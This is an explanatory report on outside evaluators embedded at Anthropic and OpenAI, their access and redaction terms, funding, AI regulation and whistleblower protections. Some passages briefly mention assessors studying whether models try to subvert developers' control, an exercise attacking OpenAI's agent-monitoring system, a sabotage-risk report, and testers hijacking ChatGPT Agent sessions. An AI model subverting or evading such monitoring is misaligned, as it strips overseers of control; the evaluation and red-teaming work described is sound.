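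In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun work.

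The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto the reports, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

METR published two documents on 5 November. In one of them, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed that statement, so its publication is some evidence that METR's right to publish holds in practice.

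The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, even though METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

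Before it had staff inside Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and, when summarising the answers, had counted one missing response as a "no". This may have been an innocent mistake, but it made the result look more reassuring. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It wrote an updated review to match the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but it also published the original and recommended reading that version, so the criticism stayed on record after it had led to changes.

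### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman also promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November OpenAI named its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length and argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, but he thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and reporting |
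|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; later, its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
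| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the pilot's limits. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more access, though Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information or delay publication, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

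Apollo's terms restrict what it can learn from OpenAI staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They can publish what an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain such limits and say if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

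The rule about conversations removes much of the benefit of having outsiders in the building. An employee whose managers had rejected a warning, as Boisjoly's did, could not take it to Apollo without OpenAI finding out. Even approved employees may be wary, since Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, told NPR that the assessors also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

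Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to delay a release. This term is better than anything Anthropic has announced for METR. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. If former directors are right that Altman misinformed the board about safety approvals, sending findings straight to directors is a sensible remedy. But the timetable follows the six-week pilot, not a launch, so the committee may receive the findings too late to affect a particular release.

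Transluce was due to start only in December, so it could not report before 2027. One earlier result comes from inside OpenAI. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise, published on 22 October, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another research group, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

### How the arrangements compare with Gujarat

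| | Gujarat after the reform | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Nobody: random assignment | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | A central fund | METR raises its own money | Transluce, apart from computing and workspace |
| Who sees the full findings | The plant and the regulator | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI, Transluce and a board committee |
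| Who can publish | The auditor reports to the regulator | METR, after redactions | Transluce, after redactions, but only on released models |
| Who checks the assessor | An agency repeats some measurements | No regular check | No regular check |

The two companies have partly solved the problem of paying their evaluators, but they still choose who evaluates them. Even an unpaid nonprofit that tests advanced AI has little to do if companies stop giving it access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff for the job. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from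 an audit.

METR's published criticisms count against the strongest version of this charge, since a captured evaluator probably would not have written that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But METR agreed in both the May and November reviews that the risk was low. It has not yet publicly told Anthropic that a model the company wants to release is too dangerous, which would be a much harder test of METR's independence.

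Companies could also gradually choose more lenient assessors without asking anyone to lie. If several honest groups differ in how strictly they judge, and a company keeps inviting back the one it finds most reasonable, its reports will become too favourable, for the same reason they would if a chief executive promoted a lenient head of evaluations. A regulator could prevent this by assigning assessors at random. Even if only a few groups are qualified, and some of them are specialised, it could draw lots among those able to do a given job.

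Checks on AI evaluators would need a different design from the checks on auditors in Gujarat. An auditor who falsified ten readings, each with a one-in-five chance of being measured again, would have an 11% chance of escaping every check. At the same odds, an AI evaluator who wrote two misleading reports a year would have a 64% chance. Having a second group rescore part of every report would therefore be better than occasionally repeating a whole report.

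### Money, secrecy and security

Anthropic has a more conventional arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm that also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. The Gujarat researchers used pooled funding.

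Cost is not the main obstacle to a pool. Anthropic's expected share is at least $200 million a year, while METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The companies could pay the same money into a fund run by someone else, and fix each contribution in advance so that no company could punish a bad report by paying less. The companies would lose some control over what the evaluators study, which may explain why none has done this alone.

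Secrecy is harder to overcome. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can judge it for themselves instead of relying on the evaluator. This would also make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent and harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. Cotra helped METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, and says that a careful reader of the report on it could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Six weeks after she wrote this, METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic without most of its best evidence.

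Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could speed up everyone's. But Anthropic could also give that reason to hide embarrassing evidence. A partial solution is to let the evaluator judge the redactions. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and assessed whether the stated reasons for the redactions were sound. Another partial solution is to show the full evidence to a government body that can keep secrets and has no reason to protect the company.

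Every outsider with access also gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole a digital key in March 2026 and used it to run up a large bill on publicly available models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Having assessors work on the company's devices in its offices reduces this risk but lets the company control their tools.

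### What the law requires of companies

The European Union, California and New York all regulate advanced AI, but none requires a company to get an outside evaluator's approval before releasing a model.

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories agree to:

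- commission independent outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator;
- send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time they release it;
- report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The code also touches on risk culture, which the companies' own frameworks leave out. It lists signs of a healthy one, such as giving staff who assess risks enough independence and suitable incentives, and using anonymous surveys to find out whether employees feel able to raise concerns. These are examples rather than firm rules, but a regulator could ask for the survey results.

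The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outsiders took part, but they need not involve any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious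 injury. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so it may miss a dangerous model that a company trained more efficiently.

Under SB 53, a company can break the law by ignoring its previously voluntary framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Compliance can therefore depend on a framework's wording, which the company itself writes. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A company that considered only the fine would launch in the earlier example, where a delay cost $20 million.

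New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Whom an employee may warn

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which covers most evaluators. A company may not punish such an employee for warning the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1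 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Under these definitions, a tester who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off would probably not have qualified for protection. The act also does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may warn, so someone who took a concern to METR would have to rely on the company's permission or another law. California's general whistleblower statute covers all employees, but it mainly protects reports of lawbreaking, and much dangerous conduct in AI development is legal.

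Where SB 53 does apply, once an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That standard would make it harder for an employer to justify a dismissal with a vague allegation that the employee mishandled information.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports. The company must give the employee who made a report monthly updates. It must also tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter, leaving out anyone whom a report accuses, which would help when the complaint is about the chief executive. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized yearly summaries of employees' warnings. These summaries should give outsiders their first official indication of how often evaluators use the law.

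The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive protects people who report to their employer or to the authorities, and in some circumstances those who go public, but it offers little protection to an evaluator employed in San Francisco.

The United States has federal whistleblower laws for particular subjects, such as securities fraud, but they fit AI safety poorly. In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators, and they had to frame a worry about AI safety as a matter for the financial regulator. Federal trade-secrets law also lets people confidentially disclose secrets to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, but that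 does not help if the danger is lawful. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers as well as violations, even if they report them only inside the company.

Company policies can go further than the law. In January 2026 OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns, after AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, had sent it detailed criticism of the old version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. Nine months after the change, OpenAI and the three employees it had dismissed were publicly disputing which conduct the company allowed. An employee can ask a court to interpret a statute, but a company interprets its own policy and can change it.

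### Testing by governments

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, followed within months. Both employ technical experts who can test a model before its release. These experts have no shares in the developer and do not need its fees, and some can use classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks that a nonprofit could not obtain.

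OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both institutes, as well as with METR, Apollo Research and another private evaluator. It gave assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. Early access matters because a company can fix a flaw more easily before it has announced a launch date.

The institutes have found real problems. In July 2025 the American centre discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Its testers could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with another attack. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. A company has good reason to act on a finding like this, since the repair was quick and the flaws would have angered customers. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a company would respond if an institute recommended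 a three-month delay.

Neither government gave its new institute the power to block a launch. The institutes test models under voluntary agreements, so a company that disliked their findings could release the model anyway or offer less access next time. Ministers could respond in public, and few companies would want to explain why they had ignored a government's warning about biological weapons. But the officials and ministers above the testers may also want their country's AI industry to succeed, and this pressure works only if they don't hold back the warning.

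The European Commission has stronger powers. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, and order a company to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. But the experts it appoints may come from the same small group of people who assess the companies. A company also doesn't have to deliver its risk report until it releases the model, so unless officials have asked questions earlier, they will usually be deciding whether to withdraw a model people are already using.
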